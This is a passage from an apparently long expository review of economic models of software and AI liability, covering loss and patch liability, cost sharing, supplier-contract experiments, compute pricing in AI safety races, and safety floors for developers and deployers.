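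August's summary of the work, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, compares three policies. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates customers for some or all of their losses from zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Under patch liability, the vendor compensates them for the cost of patching. Under a security standard, the government requires the vendor to meet a certain level of security when developing the product.

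Loss liability mostly reduced welfare, even when it led the vendor to invest more in security. The vendor limited its exposure by raising the price so that fewer customers bought the software.

Two customers are enough to reproduce this effect. Suppose a bank values a program at 100 and expects to lose 20 to attacks, while a bakery values it at 50 and expects to lose 5. The vendor charges both the same price and can halve all losses by spending 8 on security.

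| Policy | Does the vendor invest? | Price | Who buys | Vendor's profit | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 45 | both | 90 | 125 |
| full loss liability | yes | 100 | bank only | 82 | 82 |
| standard requiring the investment | yes | 47.50 | both | 87 | 129.50 |

With no policy, the vendor sets a price the bakery will accept, and the bakery cares little about security. Investing would raise that price by only 2.50, or 5 over two sales, so the vendor does not invest. Liability gives the vendor a reason to invest but also makes it responsible for the bank's losses, so it earns more by selling only to the bank, at a price of 100. Under the standard, the vendor invests and both customers still buy.

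If customers were all alike, liability would change much less. Suppose each values the program at 100 and knows it will lose 20 on average. Without liability, the vendor can charge only 80, so it already gains 1 from every unit of loss it prevents. Under full liability, it could charge 100 and would pay out 20, leaving it with the same profit and the same reason to invest. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security*, which also models a monopolist vendor, likewise identifies differences in customers' losses as a key factor in whether liability works.

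August recommends security standards where zero-day attacks are unlikely, because vendors then have too little incentive to write secure software. Where zero-day attacks are more likely, he recommends that the vendor share the cost of patching, because this gets customers to behave more safely. For example, a patch might cost a customer 10 to install and save it 6, but save other customers another 8. The customer will not install it, although the patch saves 14 in total. If the vendor pays half the cost of installation, the customer pays 5 to save 6, so it installs the patch. If the vendor instead pays half of the customer's losses, the customer still pays 10 for installation but saves only 3, so it does not install the patch.

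Patch liability can take the form of a discount instead of a lawsuit or a direct payment. August suggests that a vendor could give a discount to customers who agree to patch properly. In a later model by August, Dao and Kim, the vendor charges for the right to decide when to patch and gives a discount to customers who accept automatic updates. This greatly reduces the number of unpatched systems and raises profits. But when automatic updates cost users little, society can end up worse off, because the vendor's pricing again shrinks the market.

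The case against loss liability is weaker for the hospital tool. The bank and the bakery suffer their own losses, so the price they will pay reflects at least some of the risk. A patient injured by a bad summary did not buy the tool, and the price the hospital will pay reflects the risk of injury only if the hospital expects to pay for such injuries.

The policies were also mostly hypothetical. Musser (2025) observes that US tort law generally does not make developers pay for the economic harm that flawed code causes, although interest in a federal law that would do so was renewed around the time of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025) finds that users still bear most of the harm.

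### Sharing a precaution's cost and sharing a loss

Both software models treat paying for a precaution and paying for a loss as different instruments. The economics of accident law explains the difference. In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell framed the field's central question as how a liability rule changes what the injurer and the victim do before an accident. Lam (2015) applies this approach to software security, where both the vendor and the user can take precautions.

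The clinical test in the earlier example costs the deployer 30 and prevents 50 in expected accident costs. Suppose an extra evaluation would cost the developer 20 and prevent another 50. Both firms should go ahead.

| Who pays for an accident | Deployer's test | Developer's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| deployer | runs it | skips it |
| developer | skips it | runs it |
| each pays half | skips it | runs it |
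| developer if it skipped its evaluation, otherwise deployer | runs it | runs it |

An equal split halves each firm's saving to 25, which is enough to justify the developer's evaluation but not the deployer's test. The negligence rule in the last row succeeds because neither firm can pass on the consequences of its own carelessness. However, the court has to know which evaluation the developer should have run and whether the developer ran it.

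Sharing the cost of the test can fix the problem with splitting the loss equally. If the developer pays half of both the loss and the cost of the test, the deployer compares a cost of 15 with a saving of 25 and runs the test. In general, the deployer decides correctly if the developer's share of the cost equals its share of the loss. For the same reason, 0.67 was the best share for both firms together in the earlier cost-share example, where the developer received two thirds of the benefit of safety work. Too large a share causes waste. If the deployer bears the whole loss and the developer pays half of the testing bill, the deployer will run a test that costs 60 and is worth 50.

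Shavell's 1980 analysis also separated how carefully a firm acts from how much of the activity it undertakes. Under the negligence rule, a developer that has run its evaluation pays nothing for accidents, so it has no reason to turn away customers with dangerous uses. Under strict liability, it would pay however careful it had been, so it would have to include the expected harm in its price. This price increase is useful when the victims are third parties. The vendor in August and Tunca's model also raised its price and sold less, but most of the losses it avoided this way would have fallen on customers who had chosen to buy.

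Gudmundsson, Hougaard and Sethuraman (2024), in *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment*, extend the analysis to a chain of firms in which one failure makes every later firm fail too. They prove that an obvious rule, making the first firm to fail pay for everything, can be arbitrarily inefficient. If the largest losses come at the end of a long chain, every earlier firm spends heavily to avoid triggering them, and total spending can exceed the losses at stake.

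Under the efficient rule, later firms pay part of the loss because they might have failed anyway. Suppose a faulty model costs the deployer 100, and the failure of the deployer's product then costs the hospital 1,000. With a sound model and both firms investing efficiently, the deployer would still have failed one time in ten. The developer should therefore pay 100 plus nine tenths of 1,000, or 1,000 in total, and the deployer should bear the remaining 100. If the developer had to pay the full 1,100, it would spend money trying to prevent some harm that its efforts could not prevent.

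This result assumes that the firms can pay. Gudmundsson and colleagues mention the recall of faulty Takata airbags, where carmakers had to cover part of the cost after Takata filed for bankruptcy. A small deployer could likewise owe far more after an accident than it owns. A cost share reduces this problem because the developer pays before any accident happens.

### Leaders and followers in the laboratory

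All these results assume that followers choose whatever earns them the most. Huck, Müller and Normann (2001) tested this assumption in *Stackelberg Beats Cournot*, using duopolies like von Stackelberg's. In some markets one participant chose an output first and the other saw it, while in others both chose at the same time. The researchers ran each kind of market both with randomly changing partners and with fixed pairs.

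Total output was higher with a leader in both versions, as the theory predicts. But followers often produced more than their best response when a leader tried to exploit its position. Leaders would have done much better by producing less than the theory predicts.

In the earlier two-firm example, the follower can punish the leader at little cost. If the leader makes 6 units, the follower earns 9 by making 3. Making a fourth unit lowers the follower's profit to 8 and the leader's from 18 to 12. A leader who expected the follower to make 4 units whatever the leader did would do best to make 4 as well, for a profit of 16. Backward induction rules out a threat to answer 6 units with 4, but some people will give up a little profit to hurt a leader they think is greedy.

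Keeping the same partner also let participants cooperate. In the markets with simultaneous choices, participants in fixed pairs partly colluded by holding back output to keep the price up, while those who changed partners settled at the equilibrium.

### Supplier contracts in the laboratory

Ho and Zhang's *Designing Pricing Contracts for Boundedly Rational Customers* (2008) tested a contract with a fixed fee. Suppose a manufacturer makes a product for 2 per unit and sells it to a retailer, which sells 10 − P units at a price of P. The firms' joint profit is highest, at 16, when the retail price is 6. If the manufacturer can set only a wholesale price, it charges 6. The retailer then adds its own margin and charges 8, which reduces the joint profit to 12, or 75 per cent of the maximum.

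A fixed fee should solve this problem. If the manufacturer sells at cost, the retailer chooses a price of 6, and the manufacturer can then collect nearly all of the joint profit of 16 as a fee. Efficiency, the joint profit as a share of the maximum, should reach 100 per cent. The contract can state the fee separately or fold it into the unit price as a quantity discount, and the result should be the same because the retailer pays the same total either way.

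Ninety-four undergraduates at a university on the US West Coast played the game, 48 with a separate fee and 46 with a quantity discount. Efficiency was 69.5 per cent with the fee and 76.4 per cent with the discount. Retailers rejected about a quarter of the offers with a fee, and a rejected offer left both sides with nothing. These rejections account for roughly 26 of the 30 percentage points of efficiency lost under the fee, and prices that were too high account for the rest.

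The manufacturers were already asking for much less than they could get in theory. With a separate fee, they charged an average of 3.96 per unit plus a fee of 5.24. On those terms, a retailer that responded optimally would keep about 3.9 and the manufacturer about 11.2. Ho and Zhang attribute the retailers' reluctance to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than an equal forgone gain. In their account, the fee feels like an upfront loss. A dislike of uneven deals could produce the same rejections, and the contract terms alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

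Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for “Designing Pricing Contracts for Boundedly Rational Customers”*, repeated the experiment at two universities with more participants.

| Experiment | Participants | Offers accepted, fee | Offers accepted, discount | Efficiency, fee | Efficiency, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | 74% | 82% | 69.5% | 76.4% |
| Texas at Dallas | 263 | 76% | 71% | 63.6% | 63.2% |
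| Michigan | 120 | 81% | 84% | 70.7% | 75.4% |

The advantage of the discount disappeared in Texas and was not statistically significant in Michigan, where the team recruited fewer students than planned. In *Author Response to Replication of Ho and Zhang (2008)*, Ho and Zhang (2022) blamed the first round of sessions in Texas. Students there had struggled to calculate the discount, some getting the order of operations wrong, and had grown frustrated with the long waits. In a 2023 addendum, Ho and Zhang pooled only the later sessions from both sites and found efficiency of 71.3 per cent with the discount and 66.3 per cent with the fee, a significant difference.

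They chose this grouping after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, though the first sessions did have problems. The evidence that wording affected the offers is stronger. At both sites, manufacturers who offered a discount set a lower unit price and a higher fee, as in the original study. Under any grouping, a contract that should have reached 100 per cent averaged no more than about 76 per cent.

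Katok and Wu (2009), in *Contracting in Supply Chains*, had each of 200 Penn State students play either a retailer facing a computerised supplier or a supplier facing a computerised retailer. With no human opponents, participants could not treat each other unfairly, so any shortfall had to come from errors or individual biases.

The retailer must order stock before it knows demand, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. A unit costs 3 to make and sells for 12. An order of 75 maximizes the two firms' combined expected profit. But at a wholesale price of 7.50, the most profitable for the supplier, the retailer should order only 37.5 because it alone bears the cost of unsold stock. Two contracts should raise the order to 75. In a buyback, the retailer pays 9 per unit and gets 8 back for each unit it fails to sell. Under revenue sharing, it pays 1 per unit ordered and 8 more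 for each unit sold. Both contracts have the retailer pay the supplier a net 9 for each unit sold and 1 for each unit left over.

| Contract | Predicted order | Average order by human retailers | Average order that human suppliers' terms induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | 37.5 | 42.0 | 37.4 |
| Buyback | 75 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Revenue sharing | 75 | 64.1 | 49.7 |

These averages come from each participant's first 100 rounds. Both contracts beat the plain wholesale price, but only by part of the predicted amount. Because profit changes slowly near the best order, the loss in money was smaller than one would expect from the orders. A retailer that ordered 55.6 units every time would bring in about 93 per cent of the maximum joint profit.

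The suppliers fell short because they would not take on enough risk. To get the retailer to order 75 units, they had to set its cost for each unsold unit at about 1, but they set it at 2.55 on average under the buyback and 4.41 under revenue sharing. A developer might be just as reluctant to cover part of a deployer's accident losses, because it too would be accepting a risk that it could leave with the other firm.

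Katok and Wu also varied the description of the task. In one treatment, demand lay between 50 and 150, and human retailers ordered 115.8 units under the buyback and 102.9 under revenue sharing. In another, demand was the same, but the instructions described it as 50 guaranteed units plus 0 to 100 more. Retailers then ordered less under the buyback (102.7 units) than under revenue sharing (115.0). Loss aversion predicts this reversal because the description changes which payments feel like losses. After another 100 rounds, the two contracts led to nearly equal orders under both descriptions.

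### From students to firms

Katok and Wu's participants earned 19 dollars on average. A developer negotiating a contract worth millions can hire analysts and lawyers, so it will not lose a deal because someone misread the order of operations. Katok and Wu expect training and decision tools to reduce errors, but not concern for fairness. But their participants had 200 rounds to learn, while a firm may sign such a contract only once every few years.

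Firms also decide in groups. Müller and Tan (2011), in *Who acts more like a game theorist?*, compared groups with individuals in a Stackelberg market. Earlier experiments with other games had found groups closer to the theoretical equilibrium. Müller and Tan found no significant difference in single-round markets, and in repeated markets groups were further from the equilibrium than individuals. Group decision-making therefore does not ensure that the theory's predictions will hold.

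In the models, the leader's best offer often leaves the follower no better off than if it refused. The experimental finding most likely to matter for safety costs is that people tend to refuse such offers, and leaders learn to expect this. In *Experimental Investigation of Supplier-Retailer Contracts*, Keser and Paleologo (2004) found that suppliers charged less than the theory predicted and that the two sides divided profits more evenly.

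In the earlier example of two deployers with an access fee, the developer kept the small deployer until the fee reached about 0.43. If the small deployer made a modest demand for fairness, refusing any terms that left it with a profit below 0.1, the developer would have to offer both deployers a higher cost share to keep it, and would let it go once the fee reached about 0.32. At fees between about 0.32 and 0.43, a model that ignored fairness would wrongly predict both that the small deployer stays and that the large one receives generous support.

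Ho and Zhang's participants met a new partner every round, but a developer and a deployer may renew their contract for years. In an experiment by Loch and Wu (2008), which Katok and Wu cite, the same supplier and retailer dealt with each other repeatedly. Their joint profit rose when they cared about the relationship and fell when they cared about status.

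## Compute prices as a lever on safety spending, 2023

A cost share requires the leader to tell safety work apart from everything else a follower does. A leader can avoid this problem by changing the price of something all AI work needs. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled the price of compute as such a lever. The leader, which they call the principal, sets the price to make a disaster less likely. It could be a cloud company with market power or a government that subsidises purchases. The model has no deployers, and its followers are rival developers who buy compute at that price and divide it between safety and performance.

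The leader does not need to audit anyone to change compute prices, but it cannot control how developers use the compute. A developer can use cheap chips to test a model for dangerous behaviour or to train a stronger one.

### Safety, performance and the prize

Each developer buys x units of compute for safety and y units for performance, at a price of r per unit. Its performance p and safety s are

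p = B × y^β

s = A × x^α / p^θ.

The odds that the developer does not cause a disaster are s, so the probability is s/(1 + s). Odds of 9 to 1, for example, mean a 90 per cent chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and the exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with compute. If α is 0.5, four times as much safety compute doubles s.

The exponent θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds that the system is safe, and with α at 0.5 the developer needs four times as much safety compute to restore them. If θ is 0, performance doesn't affect the odds. A negative θ means better systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues suggest this might happen where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

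They describe a high θ as a large "safety tax", a term they take from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It means the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent one that is not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the similar term "alignment tax" for the computing and time that safety work takes up in a race.

Developers compete for a single prize, and each one's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. If there are two developers and one's system performs twice as well as the other's, its chance of winning is two in three. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss of d.

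The model has two versions of the risk. In the first, every developer can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one, σ, is the product of the developers' chances of avoiding one. In the second, only the winner can cause a disaster, so σ is the average of those chances, weighted by each developer's chance of winning. If two equally capable developers have 90 and 80 per cent chances of avoiding a disaster, σ is 72 per cent in the first version and 85 per cent in the second. Helping the safer developer win reduces the risk directly only in the second version, because in the first a developer is equally dangerous whether it wins or loses.

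With the prize set at 1, a developer's payoff in the first version is

σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x + y).

### When dearer compute makes a disaster less likely

The first result is that when identical developers all pay the same price for compute, a higher price makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β.

For two developers that can each cause a disaster, we can derive this from their best responses. When each has an even chance of winning, its bills for safety and performance are

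rx = ασ(½ + d)/(1 + s)

ry = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + d)/(1 + s)].

The price r does not appear on the right-hand side of either formula, so if safety stayed the same, doubling the price would leave both bills unchanged and halve both amounts of compute. But halving x and y multiplies s by 2^(θβ − α), so safety cannot stay the same. It rises if θ is greater than α/β and falls if θ is less than α/β.

When α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. Doubling all compute multiplies each developer's odds of safety by 1.19 if θ is 0.5 and by 0.84 if θ is 1.5. In the second case, the extra performance lowers the odds more than the extra safety work raises them.

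The next table shows the model's solution for both cases, using invented numbers. The prize is 100, each developer loses 50 if there is a disaster, and at a price of 1 each developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing one.

| θ | Price of compute | Safety compute per developer | Performance compute per developer | Chance of no disaster | Payoff per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4.05 | 8.10 | 81.0% | 18.9 |
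| 0.5 | 2 | 2.20 | 3.84 | 79.0% | 16.9 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 81.0% | 22.9 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.93 | 2.24 | 82.1% | 23.8 |

The changes are small because developers also adjust how they divide their compute. When θ is 0.5, the share they use for safety rises from 33 to 36 per cent as the price doubles, yet a disaster becomes more likely. When θ is 1.5, that share falls from 50 to 46 per cent and each developer's spending on safety falls slightly, from 4.05 to 3.85, but a disaster becomes less likely because their systems are weaker. A regulator that judged the policy by safety budgets would therefore reach the wrong conclusion in both cases.

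When θ is 1.5, both developers also gain from the higher price, because each is as likely to win as before and less likely to lose the prize to a disaster.

### A discount for one developer

The leader may also be able to charge developers different prices. Jensen and colleagues point out that cloud companies already do this, as in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Their second result is that a large enough discount for a single developer can bring the risk of disaster as close to zero as the leader likes, provided the developers lose something in a disaster. A small discount can increase the risk.

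Both effects appear in the example with θ at 1.5, where one developer still pays 1 per unit and the leader covers part of the other's price.

| Discount | Favoured developer's chance of winning | Chance of no disaster | Cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 81.0% | 0 |
| 50% | 56% | 80.7% | 8 |
| 90% | 69% | 81.4% | 58 |
| 99% | 82% | 84.8% | 434 |
| 99.9% | 89% | 88.9% | about 2,900 |

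At half price, the favoured developer buys more compute for both performance and safety. The extra performance slightly outweighs the extra safety work, so its system becomes a little less safe. The other developer, facing a stronger rival, also ends up with a slightly less safe system, and its payoff falls from 22.9 to 17.6.

With a very large discount, the favoured developer is so far ahead that more performance would barely improve its chance of winning, so it can put more compute into safety to protect the prize. At a discount of 99.9 per cent, 96 per cent of its compute goes to safety, compared with half with no discount.

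Jensen and colleagues do not count the subsidy's cost. In the example, a leader would have to spend more than four times the value of the prize to reduce the risk of disaster from 19 to about 15 per cent. A government might still think this worthwhile if a disaster would mostly hurt people outside the industry. Jensen and colleagues solve only the followers' side of the game and compare a few possible prices. They do not give the leader a budget, so they cannot identify the leader's best price.

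The second result also assumes that the size of the prize is fixed. If a better system earns more, the favoured developer has reason to keep improving performance long after its rival has fallen behind. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the result would not strictly hold in that case. This is a serious limitation for commercial AI, where a more capable model can attract more customers and do more valuable work. A leader that relied on the result could make one developer dominant without any assurance that this developer had stopped racing.

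### Which developer to help

The other two results apply when the developers differ and the leader can afford only a moderate subsidy. The table covers these results and another case from the paper's appendix. Each entry gives the developer whose subsidy leads to more safety, though offering no subsidy may lead to even more.

| Difference between developers | Every developer can cause a disaster | Only the winner can |
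|---|---|---|
| One gets more performance from its compute | the less productive if θ is low, the more productive if θ is high | the more productive if θ is above −1 |
| One thinks safety is much harder to achieve | no general rule | the one that thinks it harder |
| One would lose more from a disaster | the one that would lose less if θ is low, otherwise no general rule | mostly the same, with exceptions near θ = 0 |

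When developers differ in productivity, Jensen and colleagues attribute the reversal to the gap between them. When θ is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety. Subsidising the stronger one widens its lead and pushes the weaker one to cut corners on safety, so helping the weaker one is better. When θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety, and close competition makes them more so. Helping the stronger one then relieves some of the competitive pressure on it.

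In the main illustration, one developer gets twice the performance from the same compute, and a subsidised developer pays half price for it. At moderately high values of θ, the best policy is to subsidise only the more productive developer. At still higher values, giving no subsidy is best, and subsidising only the more productive developer is second best.

There is some experimental evidence that developers who fall behind may cut corners. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), race position and the opponent's behaviour influenced unsafe choices, but these findings came from exploratory analyses and the experiment focused on private risk. A developer that can cause a disaster for everyone may behave differently.

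The second row of the table is about beliefs. Some developers overestimate A, the productivity of safety work. A developer that thinks A is eleven times its true value believes its odds of safety are 99 to 1 when they are 9 to 1. Improving the odds by a tenth would reduce its chance of causing a disaster by about 0.8 percentage points, but the developer expects a reduction of only 0.09, so it sees little reason to do more safety work. In the model, each developer knows its rivals' beliefs but does not change its own.

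If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer is overconfident enough, subsidising its more cautious rival is always better. If their beliefs differ less, subsidising the overconfident developer may be safer. The rule also fails if every developer can cause a disaster, probably because an overconfident developer remains dangerous after it loses.

A developer may instead be cautious because a disaster would cost it more. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising this developer is often worse than subsidising its less cautious rival. The rival responds more strongly to competition, so it cuts corners when the cautious developer gets the subsidy, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for this. If the rival gets the subsidy, it has a lead and can spend more on safety, and the cautious developer will not sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

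In one example, a disaster would cost one developer twice as much as the other, and subsidising the less cautious developer is better at every value of θ shown. If safety work is instead ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, subsidising the more cautious developer becomes better at high values of θ.

A government that wants to support the most responsible developer would therefore need to know why that developer is cautious, how cautious it is compared with its rivals, and whether a losing developer could still cause a disaster. It would also need an estimate of θ. Without this information, the government could increase the risk by giving the more careful developer a moderate subsidy.

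### How far to trust the results

Jensen and colleagues could solve their model with formulas only in simple cases. For the rest, their program starts with a guess at each developer's spending, then repeatedly replaces each guess with that developer's best response to the others' last choices until the numbers stop changing. This process usually settles, but it isn't guaranteed to. They tested each claim at many combinations of parameters, and describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not mathematical results. The derivation above supports the first result more strongly for two identical developers, but the results for developers that differ are supported only by the tests.

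Developers in the model also cannot enter or leave the market. A high price might drive out a weak developer and eliminate its risk, or it might keep out a new, more careful one. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) let firms decide when to enter. They find that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but also that firms may delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments.

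The largest gap is in the evidence for the formula for s. By 2023, several studies had found that the performance of neural networks follows a power law in compute. Jensen and colleagues cite two papers from 2021 and 2022 in which results on some safety benchmarks followed a similar pattern, but they say this relationship has been studied far less for safety. A benchmark score is also very different from the probability of avoiding a disaster. Jensen and colleagues report no estimate of θ, although their first result depends on whether θ is above or below α/β.

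Compute is also only part of the cost of safety. Raters, red-teamers and clinical reviewers do much of the work, and higher chip prices do not make their time more expensive. If safety work used only people's time and the developer's bills stayed the same, doubling the price of compute would halve the compute used for performance and leave safety work unchanged. A higher price would then reduce the risk for any θ above 0. The case for raising compute prices is therefore stronger if safety depends mainly on people than if it depends on large automated evaluations.

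### Earlier race models

The 2023 model develops an idea from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and then avoids a disaster with probability s. Enmity, e, measures how bad it is for a team if a rival wins, from 0, when the team does not mind, to 1, when a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

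When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε increases its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, so the cut also reduces its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If all teams know each other's capabilities, these risks rise to 67 and 83 per cent, because a leading team with a close rival knows it has to cut safety.

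A subsidy cannot work in this model because teams get their capabilities by chance rather than buying them. Jensen and colleagues add a market for compute. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, instead change the value of winning by having all firms promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes losing less bad.

Suppose the leading firm is 0.3 ahead in capability, enmity is 1, and the firms pledge half the prize to causes they value 80 per cent as much as having the money themselves. The leader's safety rises from 0.30 to 0.54. Its expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.49, and each loser's rises from 0 to 0.22. Unlike a compute subsidy, the pledge needs no outside money, but the winner has to keep it when it may be powerful enough to break it.

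Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled rival developers who reward or punish each other, although Jensen and colleagues describe this work as a study of government taxes and subsidies. In the model, a safe developer can slow an unsafe one, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, or speed up another safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

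In this model, unsafe developers work faster but risk losing everything in a disaster. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, safety is better for developers as a group once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33 per cent. But developers copy whichever strategy earns more, and safety becomes the norm only when the risk exceeds about 78 per cent. Between those levels, punishment usually reduces unsafe behaviour more than rewards do. At lower risks, effective punishment can suppress fast development that would have benefited the group, but rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high.

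These rewards and punishments depend on how a developer has behaved, whereas a compute price is the same however the developer uses the compute. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future work combine the two by offering a discount to developers that commit to a certain level of safety. That would stop a developer from using the whole discount to race, but the leader would again have to verify safety.

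### Prices, taxes and resources in 2026

Later models also find that more resources can either raise or lower the risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. More resources per firm always bring it sooner, but their effect on risk changes direction at a critical number of firms. Below that number, firms expect to benefit from reaching the goal, while above it they expect a loss but race anyway, because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt them too.

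When there are few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda says that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them. For Jensen and colleagues, the effect of cheaper compute depends on θ, which is hard to measure. The number of firms is easier to observe, but a regulator would still have to work out the critical number below which extra resources can improve safety.

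A different model suggests that, while a race continues, a policy may reduce risk more by slowing capability research than by funding safety work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers as AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the illustrative scenario, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Requiring each developer to use a quarter of its compute for safety cuts the risk to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on the share of compute used for capability research stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 4.1 per cent. These figures come from assumed risks, not estimates. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where safety improves at a steady rate outside the firms' control, even very fast safety progress does not rule out an equilibrium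 in which two firms race.

If a cloud company raises the price of compute, it keeps the extra money, but a government could tax compute and spend the revenue on safety. In the earlier example with θ at 1.5, a tax that doubled the price would raise 8.3 from the two developers, more than the 7.7 they would then spend on safety. If public research can replace some of the developers' own safety work, how the government spent the revenue could therefore matter more than the small effect of the price itself.

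Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish taxes that discourage harmful activity from those that redistribute its costs and those that pay for regulation. They warn that a tax may be hard to measure, drive activity elsewhere or fall on someone other than the intended payer. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing the use of AI models at the point of sale to address lost tax revenue and falling living standards, not to pay for safety. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) considers compute subsidies that reach deployers through a developer's prices.

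A second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines more directly who should give up compute for safety. Its model has one developer and a regulator, and no race. The developer starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety and 45 per cent serving customers. If the extra compute for safety comes from the customers' share, they get less service now. If it comes from capability research, safety work has more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute freed when that research ends.

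In the baseline scenario, the resources for extra safety work should come from customers alone if they would get more than 63.5 per cent of compute after the research ends. Below that level, some should come from capability research too. Either way, if customers give up services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would otherwise receive during the period, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, provided most of the extra safety work comes early. In this model, a developer can therefore fund more safety work entirely by giving its customers poorer service, without raising its prices.

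## Safety floors for developers and deployers, 2023 to 2026

A public authority can set a safety floor that firms must meet, whereas a compute price leaves developers free to decide how much safety work to do. If both a developer and a deployer work on a product, the authority must also decide which firm's work the floor applies to. In a theoretical model by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, a low floor that applies only to the deployer's finished product can make that product less safe than it would be with no floor. Floors on both firms can make it safer and leave both firms better off.

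### The fine-tuning game

The original game, in *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), has no regulation. A developer and a deployer share the work of improving a product's performance. They first agree on how to split the revenue. The developer then pays to bring its model to some level of performance, and the deployer pays to improve it further by fine-tuning, which means training the model on more examples from one field, such as medical notes. In one illustration, the developer gets 80 per cent of the revenue and brings the model to a level of 21, and the deployer raises it to 25. If each unit of performance earns 1, the developer receives 20 and the deployer 5.

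Neither firm pays any of the other's costs, so each invests only because it receives a share of the revenue. A deployer that could dictate the terms might therefore still leave much of the revenue to the developer. Suppose reaching level x costs the developer x², while adding x to the developer's level costs the deployer 4x². If the deployer kept all the revenue, the developer would do nothing, and the deployer would add 0.125 and earn a profit of 0.0625. If the deployer gave up 43 per cent, the developer would bring the model to 0.21, the deployer would add 0.07, and the deployer's profit would rise to 0.143.

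In this example, the deployer would set the developer's share at 43 per cent, while the developer would set it at 100 per cent. Any share between the two is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other share would make one firm better off without making the other worse off. Laufer and colleagues prove that this holds whenever each firm's profit rises to a single peak and then falls as the share increases, provided both firms gain from the deal. The share the firms settle on within that range depends on how they bargain. They might, for instance, maximize the sum of their profits, the product or the smaller of the two.

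In a game with many deployers, Laufer and colleagues find three kinds of response. Contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers do not sell it. Suppose a product built on the unimproved model would bring in 4, and the deployer keeps half of all revenue. A deployer that pays 1 to connect the model to its own systems earns at least 1. It contributes if its first improvements cost less than the 0.5 it receives per unit of performance, and free-rides if they cost more. If improvements are that expensive and the connection would cost 2.5, the deployer abstains.

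Laufer and colleagues find that, for a broad set of cost and revenue functions, one can predict a deployer's response from its costs and revenue at the starting point and how they change with the first bit of work. A developer could therefore forecast which deployers will make improvements of their own without knowing what a large improvement would cost them.

### A floor that lowers safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added safety to the game, along with an authority that announces floors before the firms invest. A revised version appeared in the journal PNAS in July 2026. In the simplest form of the model, customers pay for safety alone. If the developer brings the model to safety level d, the deployer raises it to f, and the firms split the revenue equally, then

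developer's profit = f/2 − d²

deployer's profit = f/2 − (f − d)².

Without a floor, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, the point where its marginal cost equals its marginal return of 0.5. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm spends 0.0625 and earns 0.1875 after that cost. As in Holmstrom's teams, both firms underinvest, each adding half the safety that would maximize their combined payoff.

If the authority sets a safety floor on the finished product, the deployer has to meet it. The deployer can build on whatever safety work the developer has done, but the developer has no obligation of its own.

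| Floor on the product | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
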